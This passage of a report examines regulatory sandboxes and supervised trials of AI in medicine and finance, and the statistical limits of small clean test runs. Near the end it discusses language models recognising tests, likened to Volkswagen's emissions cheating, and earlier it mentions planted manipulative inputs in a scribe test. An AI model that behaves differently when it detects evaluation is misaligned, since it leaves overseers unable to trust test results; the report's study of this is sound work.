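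The virtual test used 100 simulated consultations, and the company planted a misleading or out-of-scope message in the text box for each one. In the real-world test, it reran 580 real consultations in the background with each safeguard switched on and off, without changing the notes that clinicians received. These are the shares of notes that showed drift:

| Safeguards switched on | Virtual test | Real consultations |
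|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

The MHRA's programme report says that out-of-scope performance fell from about 39% of real notes to 20% "with guardrails active". The company's results show that the Shell produced the fall. With the Shell alone, the figure was 17%, and adding the Context Guardrail did not improve it. The company also analysed the share of passages in each note that showed drift, and found a statistically significant effect for the Shell but not for the Context Guardrail. That share averaged 2.9% with neither safeguard, 2.8% with the Context Guardrail and 1.1% with the Shell.

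The 30% figure seems to contradict this, but the Context Guardrail probably did not cause the drop from 39%. It screens only typed text, and clinicians had typed something in just 87 of the 580 consultations. If 39% of those 87 notes showed drift, perfect screening would have fixed only 34 notes, or 6% of the total, which is less than the nine-point drop in the table. The 30% may be a misprint, because the company reports a standard deviation of 0.49. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no measure is √(p × (1 − p)), which is 0.46 when p is 30% and 0.49 when p is 39%.

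The Context Guardrail worked in the virtual test because the company had included attempts to manipulate the software. Clinicians seldom try to manipulate their own note-taking software, so the guardrail made little difference in practice. It may still be worth keeping for the rare cases when someone does. But submitting only the virtual results would have led a regulator to overestimate how much it improved ordinary notes.

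The Shell's results also need some caution, because the Shell removes statements that the consultation does not support and the drift measure counts only such statements. If the Shell and the drift measure both missed the same invented sentence, the company would record an improvement that had not happened. TORTUS AI had hoped to write the judge's questions with the workshop's participants, so that clinicians could use them to label notes for comparison, but the workshop did not produce the questions.

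The 39% figure for drift is better understood as the share of draft notes with at least one unsupported statement that might matter to a patient's care. It does not mean that TORTUS was acting as a diagnostic device in 39% of consultations. An introduction to the case study treats hallucinations as safety risks that a maker must control, and says that functions designed to support clinical decisions may indicate a wider intended purpose. Even with both safeguards on, one draft in five contained such a statement, so the clinician's review remains important. Workshop participants expected clinicians to check less carefully as they came to trust the product.

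### What the Airlock's evaluators found

The MHRA commissioned an outside evaluation of each phase, but the evaluators studied how well the programme ran, not whether the products were safe. For the pilot, a University of Nottingham team led by Carl Macrae interviewed 25 people in 29 sessions. Participants found the Airlock open and collaborative, although several companies thought it was too short to examine their problems properly. They also said it had increased their public profile and legitimacy.

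The research agency Woodnewton evaluated phase 2 and also found high satisfaction. Some participants thought the workshops were too theoretical or that people with more regulatory expertise dominated them. Technical experts wanted six to 12 months for testing rather than the roughly five available. The most common request was for the MHRA to turn what it had learned into clearer guidance. Until it does, companies outside the Airlock that read about TORTUS's 20% cannot tell whether a regulator would consider it acceptable.

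### The FDA's TEMPO pilot and Limbic

In December 2025 the FDA announced the *TEMPO Digital Health Devices Pilot*, in which companies can offer unauthorised devices to patients. The pilot is linked to ACCESS, a new payment model for treating chronic conditions under Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans. Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* explains that the FDA generally expects devices used in ACCESS to be authorised for their intended use. A company whose device lacks this authorisation can ask the FDA to use "enforcement discretion", which means choosing not to enforce certain rules. The FDA says these can include the rules on premarket authorisation and investigational devices.

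In return, the company must gather data on how the device performs. PolicyRisk's *FDA's TEMPO Pilot Speeds Up Safe Digital Health Device Access* says companies are expected to share these data with the FDA and use them to apply for authorisation. The FDA also asks companies to propose interim reports, for example every six months, on harm to patients, new risks and progress. It expects to select up to about ten American manufacturers in each of four clinical areas. The pilot covers devices that outpatients use under a clinician's supervision.

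One early participant is Limbic, whose service Unpacked provides cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured talking treatment for problems such as anxiety and depression. An AI voice agent holds scheduled 20-minute telephone sessions with Medicare patients, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. City AM reports that licensed clinicians will supervise each patient's care throughout. Patients must speak English and have access to a telephone, and MedTech Dive notes that several conditions rule patients out.

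Limbic has more published evidence than the other early participants. In *Early Lessons on What It Takes to Get a Generative AI-Enabled Medical*, Innolitics counts seven peer-reviewed papers, including a randomised, double-blind evaluation of Limbic's therapy agents in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. The other three early participants were SonderMind, which has an app to accompany mental health treatment; Cadence, which adjusts blood pressure medicines with an algorithm; and Dexcom, which combines glucose monitoring with insights from generative AI. Innolitics found that none of the three had published much about the design of the studies behind its product. The public record does not show what evidence the FDA reviewed for any of the four, so outsiders cannot tell how strong a company's evidence must be for it to be admitted.

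"Clinician oversight" could also mean several things. A therapist might listen to each call as it happens, read a transcript the next day, or review only the calls that the software flags. If a patient mentions suicide during a session, a therapist who is listening can step in at once, but one who reads transcripts may find out too late. A regulator would need to know which arrangement a company used before treating the company's safety record as evidence about the AI agent alone.

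Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, says that AI can help with the shortage of therapists only if companies deploy it with rigorous clinical evidence, oversight by clinicians and accountability for outcomes. TEMPO could supply some of that evidence, particularly about older adults, who are under-represented among people receiving psychotherapy. However, many people with anxiety or depression improve over time anyway. If Limbic reports only on patients who used Unpacked, the FDA will not be able to tell how many of those who got better would have done so without it.

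### Doctronic's prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's pilot is meant to lead to a system that renews prescriptions before a doctor sees them. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive rules for companies that want to test AI. In October 2025 it signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, an online health company, which the state could extend once by up to 12 months. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed version despite its title.

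The state promised not to enforce certain licensing rules against the system, or against doctors merely because their names appear on its renewals. Federal law still applies, so the agreement does not settle whether the FDA would regard the system as a medical device. Harmed patients can still sue Doctronic.

The system may renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled drug. The list of permitted medicines has 192 entries. They include vitamins and antihistamines, but also drugs for which a mistake could be dangerous, such as the heart-rhythm drug flecainide and blood thinners like apixaban.

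A patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, an electronic prescription network. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any blood tests the drug requires. It approves the renewal if the answers fit clinical guidelines and otherwise passes the case to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor's review. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that a renewal costs the patient $4.

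#### The evidence Doctronic offered

To support its application, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations by video or telephone. Its AI and the clinicians agreed on the most likely diagnosis in 81% of cases and on the treatment plan in 99.2%. Doctronic's chief executive and a co-founder were among the study's authors. When the state announced the pilot in January 2026, the Deseret News (2026) listed the 99% match among its key points.

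This is weak evidence about renewing prescriptions, because urgent-care patients arrive with a new problem, whereas patients who want a renewal usually need the same drug again. The hard part of renewals is spotting the few patients who should not have the drug. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 patients asking for a renewal should be refused. A system that approved everyone would agree with a careful doctor 98% of the time and miss all 20. Doctronic's agreement partly guards against this by requiring it to report approvals and refusals separately every month, which would expose a system that never refused anyone.

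#### Three stages of review

Utah planned to reduce the doctors' role in three stages, much as the MHRA's independent commission later proposed for staged authorisations:

1. A doctor checks every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. Doctors check every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it has gone out.
3. Doctors then check a sample of 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

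Dinsmore describes the first stage differently, as 250 renewals for each class of drug. The medicines on the list fall into nine classes, so that would mean 2,250 checks. The total in the signed agreement is 250 patients, an average of 1.3 for each medicine. Common drugs would account for most of these patients, so the system could reach the second stage without a doctor having checked any renewals for some of the riskier drugs.

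The agreement lists the measures Doctronic must report, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but its list of benchmarks sets no pass mark. The agreement also does not require the reviewing doctors to be independent of Doctronic. The third stage would also often miss rare mistakes. If five of 1,000 renewals in a month were dangerous, a 5% sample would miss all five about 77% of the time, and a 10% sample about 59% of the time.

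#### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. *Medical Licensing Board calls for suspension of Utah pilot program using AI* (Cabrera, 2026) reports that the board condemned the agreement. The members worried that the system would authorise refills without the necessary clinical oversight, and wrote that neither AI nor financial motives should override their duty to patients. *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (Hooper Lundy, 2026) reports that they also argued that the board was best placed to judge the system.

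The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that the pilot was still in its first stage, so a doctor was approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. It said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the state had adopted many of their suggestions. Doctronic would have to show consistent safety before moving to the second stage, and the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. The department also said that the state had no financial interest in the outcome, and complained that the board had acted outside a public meeting.

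This is a good answer to the claim that patients were already receiving prescriptions without a doctor's approval. It is less convincing about the later stages, when a patient could collect the wrong medicine before a doctor saw the renewal. The officials invited the board to review how often doctors agreed with the system and how often the system referred cases to them, but their letter gave neither figure. The public therefore still had no results to help them judge whether the board or the state was right.

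The officials also said they looked forward to involving the board more in vetting and oversight. A useful start would have been to agree a pass mark with the board before the second stage, so that both sides knew what result should stop the pilot.

Another disagreement was over what the system needs to know. On 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to patients' electronic health records. It compares the benefits of such access with the information that American clinicians usually have when they renew prescriptions. The comparison is fair because, as Doctronic points out, doctors often renew a prescription without speaking to the patient. But the patient's own doctor may have a record of an abnormal kidney test that the patient has forgotten and that a photograph of a pill bottle will not show.

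The case for the pilot is that many people struggle to see a doctor. Doctronic says all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas, and patients who run out of medicine can become seriously ill. A commentator in Drug Topics (2026) doubted the system would reach everyone who needs it. Some patients lack internet access, and many learn only from the pharmacy that they have no refills left. If the system's users are mostly confident with technology, a good safety record among them may not hold for patients who find the questions harder to answer.

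### What firms need to enter and can claim afterwards

| Scheme | Before entry | Effect on patients | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Airlock | A product that is ready to test and raises a regulatory question | Outputs stay out of care | A published case study, but no approval |
| TEMPO | Selection by the FDA, on evidence that is not public | Patients use the device under a clinician's supervision | Data to support an application for authorisation |
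| Utah | A detailed deployment and safety plan, which the state vets | Patients receive renewed prescriptions | A final report to the state, but no endorsement |

None of these schemes entitles a company to say that a regulator has found its product safe. The Airlock's case study on AutoImpression opens with a disclaimer that the results do not imply any deficiency in the product. The phase 2 case studies state that they represent the companies' views, not MHRA policy. In TEMPO, enforcement discretion lets a company offer its device without authorisation, but the company must still apply for it.

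Utah's terms are the most explicit. Its agreement with Doctronic says that it is not an endorsement and bars the company from mentioning it in advertising, media or promotional material without the state's written approval. Yet the Utah Department of Commerce announced the pilot under the headline *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. A patient who saw that headline could reasonably think that Utah had already decided the system was safe.

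## Sandboxes and live testing in finance

A medical AI company joins TEMPO or the Utah pilot because the rules would otherwise keep its product away from patients. A British lender can normally start using a new model without the FCA's approval, so it seldom has that reason to join a trial. AI Live Testing mostly offers firms help, including technical support and advice on how the rules apply. Towers says it targets "POC paralysis", in which a firm builds a working proof of concept (POC) but never gets beyond the pilot. The FCA wants to learn how a firm can show that an advanced model produces good outcomes.

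### Who can take part

Applicants must either sell financial products or supply AI models that matter to financial services. The system must also serve a financial purpose, so the FCA may reject a tool for marketing or human resources. The firm should plan to deploy the system within a few months. It should already have identified the system's risks and be able to explain how it would test for them in live use.

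The FCA seems to have loosened its requirement for testing before entry. In its *Proposal for AI Live Testing* (2025), applicants had to demonstrate "effective pre-deployment testing". Under the current terms of reference, they need to have done "some" testing. This is still more than the MHRA asked of companies in the AI Airlock pilot.

An FCA panel chooses among the eligible firms. It looks for a mix of large and small firms, and considers how innovative each firm's use of AI is and how much it might benefit consumers and markets. Because participants are not chosen at random, their results may not be typical of firms using AI.

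### From discovery to live use

Suppose a bank wants to test an AI assistant that helps customers who are behind on their loans agree a repayment plan. In the discovery phase, the bank would explain what the assistant is for, who oversees it, how it is built and how the bank has tested it. It would also have to cover security, resilience, any outside suppliers and the likely effects on customers. The bank and the FCA would then discuss the main risks, such as the assistant proposing repayments that a customer cannot afford.

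In the next phase, framework validation, the FCA and its technical partner examine the bank's plan for testing. For the risk of unaffordable repayments, the bank might propose that staff check a sample of repayment plans against customers' incomes and essential spending. The FCA and its partner would consider whether this check addresses the risk, whether the bank can collect the data it needs, and what safeguards are needed. If the bank had planned to measure only how quickly customers reached an agreement, they could point out at this stage that customers may quickly agree to repayments they can't afford.

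In the final phase, system testing, the bank runs the assistant with real customers and monitors it against the agreed risks and measures. The FCA may ask for the monitoring data, and the parties evaluate the findings together. The terms set no pass mark or minimum number of customers. Each test runs until there is enough data to form a comprehensive view, but it must finish in time for the FCA to write its evaluation.

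Much of this paperwork would also belong in a bank's ordinary model risk file. But the FCA sees the testing plan before the results come in, which would make it harder for a firm to pick a flattering measure afterwards. The firm still runs the tests itself, as companies do in the Airlock.

Advai, a specialist AI-testing company in London, provides the technical expertise. The FCA gives it everything that firms submit, including their applications. Advai's staff sign confidentiality agreements and work on FCA laptops. Advai (2025) describes its role as studying how firms test AI now, finding what works and helping to define what "good" looks like. A specialist can ask harder questions than a generalist supervisor. But Advai also sells AI testing, so it has a commercial interest in how much testing firms come to see as normal.

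Firms may hesitate to share bad results. If the bank found that its assistant had misled 200 customers, sharing that result would give the regulator evidence of a possible breach. A few firms therefore asked for a "safe harbour", which would give firms that disclosed failures some reassurance from the regulator. Respondents also wanted the scheme kept separate from the FCA's supervision. The terms of reference include neither commitment, though the FCA can give a participant individual guidance or a waiver.

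### Judging the whole system

The FCA tests the whole system, which includes the model and the staff, controls and setting around it. Its definition also covers governance and the techniques the firm uses to evaluate all of these.

Two banks could build repayment assistants on the same language model and get very different results. One might let the assistant agree plans by itself, while the other has it draft plans for trained staff to approve. A good result at the second bank would be weak evidence of how the first bank's assistant would behave. For the same reason, if one bank's trial went well, the developer could not fairly advertise its model as having passed the FCA's test.

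The broad definition is sensible, since customers deal with the whole system, but it can hide which part of the system is responsible for good results. If the second bank's customers receive good plans, the model may be drafting well, or staff may be correcting a third of its drafts. To find out, the bank would need to record the drafts as well as the final plans, much as TORTUS AI tested its two safeguards separately. This matters if the bank later cuts the number of staff who check drafts to save money.

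Including evaluation techniques in the definition is a little odd, because it makes them part of what is being evaluated. In practice, this means a firm can be criticised for poor monitoring even when the assistant appears to be behaving well.

### Output-driven validation

The FCA said in its 2025 proposal that it would explore "output-driven validation", but did not define the term. Judging by the questions it listed, the term seems to mean checking whether a system's outputs are acceptable across a range of inputs, without relying on an explanation of how the model works. The FCA asked what "input-output validation" would give confidence that results are likely to meet regulatory expectations, and what should follow if a model's output cannot be explained.

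In the FCA's example, a lender testing a new credit model might track approval rates, interest rates and loan terms across demographic groups and regions, as well as default rates in good and bad economic times. To limit the damage from mistakes, the lender could cap the number of loans during the test or have people review more of the decisions. The FCA also suggested documenting how the model reaches individual decisions, so the evidence would include more than the model's outputs.

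An output also differs from an outcome. The repayment assistant's output is a plan, and the outcome is whether the customer keeps up the payments without going short of food or heating. A bank could check thousands of plans in a week, but would have to follow customers for months to learn the outcomes. The FCA's rules for firms are mostly about outcomes, so outputs are useful evidence only if the bank has good reason to think such plans turn out well.

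#### The case for it

The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) covers 67 responses. Some respondents argued that reliable and consistently beneficial outcomes might provide enough assurance even if nobody could explain the model step by step. The philosopher London makes a similar argument about medicine.

A firm that buys a model can often examine only its outputs. Respondents complained that suppliers may not disclose known biases or margins of error, and that some update their models without telling users.

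Some respondents wanted firms to track "outcome drift" as well as changes in the model, by monitoring who is accepted, refused or flagged, and why. Suppose a lender approved 60% of self-employed applicants in January and 45% in June, although nobody had changed the model. The lender would see this shift in its approval rates but not by checking the software. It would then have to find out why, because the rates alone would not show whether these applicants' finances had worsened or, say, a data supplier had started to record irregular income incorrectly.

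#### The case against it

Respondents disagreed about whether firms can evaluate AI models adequately. Some pointed out that a model can behave very differently in use than in validation. Almost all noted that AI systems may give different results for identical inputs, so a firm has to decide how many times to repeat each test.

They also asked what score would be good enough, such as 90% or 95% accuracy, and whether a model must match the people who do the job now or do much better. One overall figure cannot settle this. Suppose reviewers check 2,000 of the repayment assistant's conversations and approve 1,900 of them, or 95%. If 100 of those conversations were with vulnerable customers and the assistant handled 80 of them properly, its success rate was 80% for vulnerable customers and about 96% for everyone else.

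A few respondents raised the problem of systems that pass work to one another. For example, one model might read a customer's bank statements, a second assess what the customer can afford and a third write the offer. If each is right 97% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only about 91% of the time. The real figure could be higher or lower, because a later model may catch an earlier mistake or make it more serious, so the firm has to test the models together to measure it.

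Some respondents doubted that firms could test well for rare but very harmful events, or simulate real conditions closely enough to predict long-term effects. Others mentioned the cost of validating every model and repeating the tests.

These objections show that output tests can be done badly and miss some things, but most of the objections apply at least as strongly to the alternatives. A firm could not use an explanation of a model's reasoning to find the right pass mark or predict a rare event with any certainty. It should instead break its results down by type of customer, test the complete chain, and keep some way to investigate why a result has changed.

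The consultation is weak evidence of how widely the financial industry holds any of these views. Only 15 of the 67 respondents were regulated firms. The other 52 included consultancies, technology companies, universities and specialists in AI governance, some of which could earn money from more testing. The FCA mostly reports that "some" or "many" respondents held a view, without giving numbers. Advai responded, as did NatWest and Palindrome, which later joined the scheme as participants.

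### The firms and what they are testing

| Cohort | Firms | Uses the FCA has named |
|---|---|---|
| First, from October 2025 | Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows, Snorkl | Debt resolution, financial advice, customer engagement, complaints handling, help with spending and saving |
| Second, from April 2026 | Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Lloyds Banking Group (Scottish Widows), Palindrome, UBS | Targeted support for investments, credit score insights, payments by AI agents, anti-money laundering detection, identity and background checks on customers |

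The FCA did not specify which firm was testing which use of AI when it announced the first cohort or the second (FCA, 2026), so a customer of Monzo or Barclays cannot tell from the announcements which AI product the bank is testing. The second cohort's technology includes AI agents, small language models and neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logical rules.

The uses need quite different measures. For a tool that explains credit scores, reviewers could check whether the customer's credit file supports its explanations. For an agent that makes payments, the firm could count payments that went to the wrong person or that the customer had not authorised.

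The number of complaints is an obvious measure for most customer-facing products, but it can mislead, especially when the product handles complaints. Suppose a bank's recorded complaints fall from 60 to 40 per 10,000 customers after it introduces an AI complaints tool. The tool may have solved problems sooner, or it may have worn people down until they gave up. The bank could learn more by contacting a random sample of customers who started a complaint and did not finish it.

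### What the FCA has published

The FCA has published the scheme's terms, the feedback from its consultation, the firms' names and a general description of what they are testing. Its announcements of the two cohorts contain no error rates, groundedness scores or complaint figures. Much of the detail is confidential, and the FCA says it will seek approval before sharing any of it.

The FCA has repeatedly delayed publishing the evaluation. In April 2025 it proposed to publish it in spring 2026. It later moved the date to the end of 2026, and the page for its *FS25/5* (2025) now lists the first quarter of 2027. The second cohort is due to finish testing by the end of December 2026.

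The FCA drew partly on lessons from AI Live Testing and the Supercharged Sandbox for its October 2026 guidance on good practice, which it updated on 1 December. In November, the FCA (2026) launched a platform that collects real examples of AI adoption to help firms spot trends and opportunities.

Such examples can help a firm design its own controls, but they don't measure how well those controls work. A report that staff reviewed an assistant's advice, for example, would also need results, such as that staff reviewed 1,000 answers, found 60 errors and corrected 45 before the customer saw them. Consultation respondents repeatedly asked the FCA to publicise success stories, because firms find examples from their peers convincing. If the FCA published only successes, readers could not tell whether the same practice had failed elsewhere.

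### Earlier experiments in the Supercharged Sandbox

The Supercharged Sandbox is for firms still working out whether an idea is feasible. They receive computing power, synthetic data and technical support, and those in the second cohort can also use Anthropic's Claude platform, according to Investment Week's *Anthropic joins forces with FCA on Supercharged Sandbox* (2026). A firm might build a prototype there and apply to AI Live Testing once it is ready for customers.

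The two schemes can produce complementary evidence. For example, the developer of a money-laundering detector could use a sandbox to create 100,000 artificial payments, including 200 that are part of a laundering scheme. Because the developer knows which payments those are, it can measure the detection rate exactly. If the detector flagged 160 of the 200, the rate would be 80%. But real criminals may not behave like the artificial ones, and a detector that has learned the patterns in the synthetic data could do much worse against them.

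In live use, the detector checks real payments, and the bank mostly does not know which of them involve laundering. If the detector flags 300 payments and investigators judge 90 of them to be suspicious, the bank knows that 30% of the alerts were useful. It does not know how much laundering the detector missed, because nobody investigated the payments that weren't flagged. The bank could compare the detector's alerts with those from its older system, or have investigators examine a random sample of the unflagged payments, though laundering is rare enough that the sample might have to be very large.

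### Hong Kong and Singapore

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which regulates the territory's banks, launched a sandbox for generative AI in August 2024 with Cyberport, a government-owned technology hub. The sandbox combines features of the FCA's two schemes by offering banks computing power, technical help and feedback from their supervisor. The first cohort, announced that December, had 10 banks and 15 uses, covering risk management, fraud prevention and customer service.

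The HKMA supervises the banks in its sandbox, so it can comment on a design before a bank has spent heavily on it. For example, a bank that learns early that the HKMA will want a person to approve each fraud alert can build that step into the tool. However, a sandbox trial gives less evidence than AI Live Testing could about how customers respond to a finished product.

In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, which the Singaporean government set up to develop ways of testing AI, ran a Global AI Assurance Pilot that was not limited to finance. It paired 17 organisations that were using generative AI, including the bank Standard Chartered, with 16 specialist testing companies. The FCA had mentioned the Foundation's work on standardised technical tests when it proposed AI Live Testing, but said it was not seeking to align with frameworks outside its remit.

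The Foundation's report on the pilot recommended looking "under the hood", because testing only an application's final output may not be enough. For example, a bank's chatbot that looks up fees in a policy document might open last year's document and still give the right fee, because the fee has not changed. A test of the answer alone would miss this fault, which will produce wrong answers as soon as the fee changes. The bank can detect it by recording which document the chatbot opened, without having to understand the language model.

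The report also advised skill and caution when using language models as judges, which is consistent with Philips's finding that its machine grader rewarded unnecessary recommendations for surgery.

### Project Noor

Supervisors in these trials still depend heavily on firms' own accounts of their models. Project Noor, the BIS's prototype tool for examining firms' models, is meant to reduce that dependence, but it has not yet produced evidence about how any firm's AI treats customers.

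If the tool works, a supervisor could compare a lender's explanation of a refusal with the tool's analysis. Disagreement would be a good reason to investigate, but agreement would be less informative if both used the same technique, such as SHAP, because they could share its weaknesses. The BIS could test the prototype on models with deliberately planted biases and report how many it found.

### Fundraising and survival

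The FCA has run a general Regulatory Sandbox for new financial products since 2016. In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues used firms' different entry dates to compare those already in the sandbox with those that were not. They found that entry increased a firm's probability of raising any capital by 50% and the amount it raised by 15%. Entrants were also more likely to survive and to file patents.

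The researchers attribute the results to the sandbox reducing regulatory costs and giving investors more information about the firms. The results are good evidence that a sandbox can help young companies, but they don't show that the companies' customers were better off. For example, a lender whose chatbot persuades people to take longer to repay their loans will collect more interest. This may please investors and help the lender survive, while its customers pay more than they needed to.

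The findings are also a poor guide to AI Live Testing, since Barclays and UBS do not need a sandbox to attract investors. The FCA reports that applications to the Regulatory Sandbox and a related advice service rose by 49% in a year, but this mainly shows that firms want its support.

The FCA could easily fill its evaluation of AI Live Testing with figures of this kind. Its 2025 proposal listed possible measures of success: how many firms applied and successfully tested models, the types of model and their uses, the potential effect on the market, and evidence of positive outcomes for consumers and markets. Only the evidence on outcomes would show whether the products treated customers well.

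## What a short supervised trial cannot establish

In its last AI Airlock test, SmartGuideline answered 436 questions without hallucinating. For a hospital thinking of buying it, this is only partial evidence of how often it will hallucinate once doctors use it every day, because 436 answers are not many and a trial differs from ordinary use.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a proportion p of cases, and each case is independent of the others. Its chance of getting through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

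(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n cases without a failure. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases would be less than 5%.

| Clean cases | Upper bound on the failure rate |
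|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 |
| 436 | 0.7%, or 1 in 145 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

SmartGuideline's true hallucination rate may be far below 0.7%. But a tool that hallucinated once in every 1,000 answers would have had about a 65% chance of producing no hallucinations in the test, so the test could not reliably distinguish such a tool from one that never hallucinates.

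If a mistake could kill someone, a regulator might want to rule out an error rate above 1 in 10,000. That takes about 30,000 cases without an error, or 300 days at a clinic that handles 100 a day. If one case goes wrong, the upper bound on the error rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of cases, and the company needs roughly 47,000 cases. In its report on phase 2 of the Airlock, the MHRA recommends performance thresholds that are clinically meaningful and statistically detectable. A limit of 1 in 10,000 may well be clinically meaningful, but no trial with a few hundred cases could show whether a product met it.

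A regulator may need fewer cases for a fixed rule, such as UpDoc's dose calculation, because engineers can check the rule itself. The number of cases matters more for a language model's free text, which nobody can check that way.

Repeated or similar cases provide less evidence than the rule assumes. The MHRA reports that SmartGuideline gave highly similar answers when testers repeated a prompt. Such consistency is good in a product, but it means asking one question 100 times provides little more evidence than asking it once.

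Statisticians can allow for similarity by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. If 600 patients each have 50 failure-free conversations and ρ is 0.2, the divisor is 10.8, so the 30,000 conversations count as about 2,800 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 1 in 930 instead of 1 in 10,000. A trial with no failures cannot show how failures cluster, so the company has to take ρ from earlier tests or assume a value.

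### Firms and users who are not typical

Regulators tend to choose firms that are ready for a trial. Firms had two weeks to apply to the Airlock's pilot, and those that wanted a virtual or real-world test needed their own data and test environment. Spain opened an early sandbox under the EU's AI Act in April 2025 and accepted 12 of 44 applicants. Innovation or technical complexity counted for 20% of the selection score. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) cites OECD advice that sandboxes suit products at the last three of nine stages of technological readiness. Ahern also suggests that some firms will stay away because they fear what a regulator might find.

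Good results from such firms are still evidence about their own products, but they are poor evidence about a less prepared competitor's, or about medical or financial AI in general.

Selection can also happen after a trial, if only successes become public. Of 20 products that each fail in 1% of cases, about seven would complete a 100-case trial without a failure. Someone who heard only about those seven would think them better than the other 13, although all 20 have the same failure rate.

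The users in a trial may also be unusual. Google's software for detecting diabetic eye disease had graded stored images as accurately as specialists before nurses in Thailand began using it. In 2020 Beede and colleagues reported that it rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images from the clinics as too poor to grade, often because the nurses had to take them in bad light. Rejecting those images was correct, but the patients then had to see a specialist elsewhere.

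In the EU, companies that test AI in real conditions should seek participants' informed consent, and people who agree to try an experimental system may be more comfortable with technology than the average customer. A large trial can also include very few people from a particular group. If 1,000 patients use a system without a failure and 50 of them speak little English, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3% for all the patients but about 6% for those 50.

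### Supervision that later ends

In the first stage of Utah's pilot, a doctor checks each of Doctronic's renewals for 250 patients before it reaches a pharmacy. If none of those patients received a dangerous renewal, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.2% on the rate of dangerous renewals from the system and the doctors together. But if the doctors catch 90% of the system's dangerous approvals, the system alone could be making them at ten times that rate, or 12%. Most of those mistakes would reach patients once doctors checked only a small sample.

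Utah can largely avoid this problem by looking at what the system decided before a doctor corrected it. Doctronic must report how often doctors agree with its system. A company that reported only harm to patients would give the system credit for the doctors' corrections.

Supervision can also weaken while the supervisor is still there. The MHRA found in phase 2 that people may check an AI system less closely as they get used to it and it keeps being right, so treating human oversight as a fixed safeguard may be inadequate. An older experiment suggests that laziness is not the only cause. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for tools, as airport staff search luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. A reviewer who catches most mistakes in a trial of an early version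 may therefore miss a larger share of them once the company has improved the system and mistakes are rarer.

### A supplier that changes the model

A clean record in a trial applies only to the version tested. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones had fallen from 84% to 51%. The cheaper GPT-3.5 had improved at the same task. A bank using either model would have had no good way to predict whether the new version would be better or worse without testing it.

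Strictly speaking, a trial provides no observations of how the system behaves after an update. In practice, a small update probably leaves most behaviour unchanged. The firm can rerun its stored test questions, but not the part of the trial that involved customers, who may react differently to a new tone or a longer answer. The firm could ask its supplier to keep the tested version available, but suppliers eventually retire old models.

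### Results measured by the firm that benefits

Airlock companies ran their own tests, in some cases on datasets the MHRA never saw, and firms in the FCA's AI Live Testing also measure their own systems. This matters even if the companies are honest. A Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, updated in 2017, found that studies of drugs and devices reported favourable results about 27% more often when the manufacturer had sponsored them. The usual checks on study methods did not explain the difference. A sponsor can influence the result of a technically sound study by choosing a weak competitor or a flattering measure.

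The rule of three also assumes that the firm notices every failure. If its reviewers spot only four in five failures, the upper bound after 436 answers with no recorded failures is 0.9%. An outsider could check the reviewers by re-marking a random sample of the cases they passed. If the outsider found no mistakes in 300 cases, they could conclude that at most about 1% of the passed cases were failures. This would be reassuring about a claimed failure rate of 5%, but do little to support a claim of 1 in 10,000.

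### Models that recognise a test

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and pollute less during the test. A language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to, because its training data include many descriptions and examples of them.

Needham and colleagues measured in 2025 how well models can tell tests from real use by showing them a mixture of transcripts from both. The best model did much better than chance, though not as well as people. Both people and models did better on transcripts of an AI agent carrying out a task than on transcripts of a chat.

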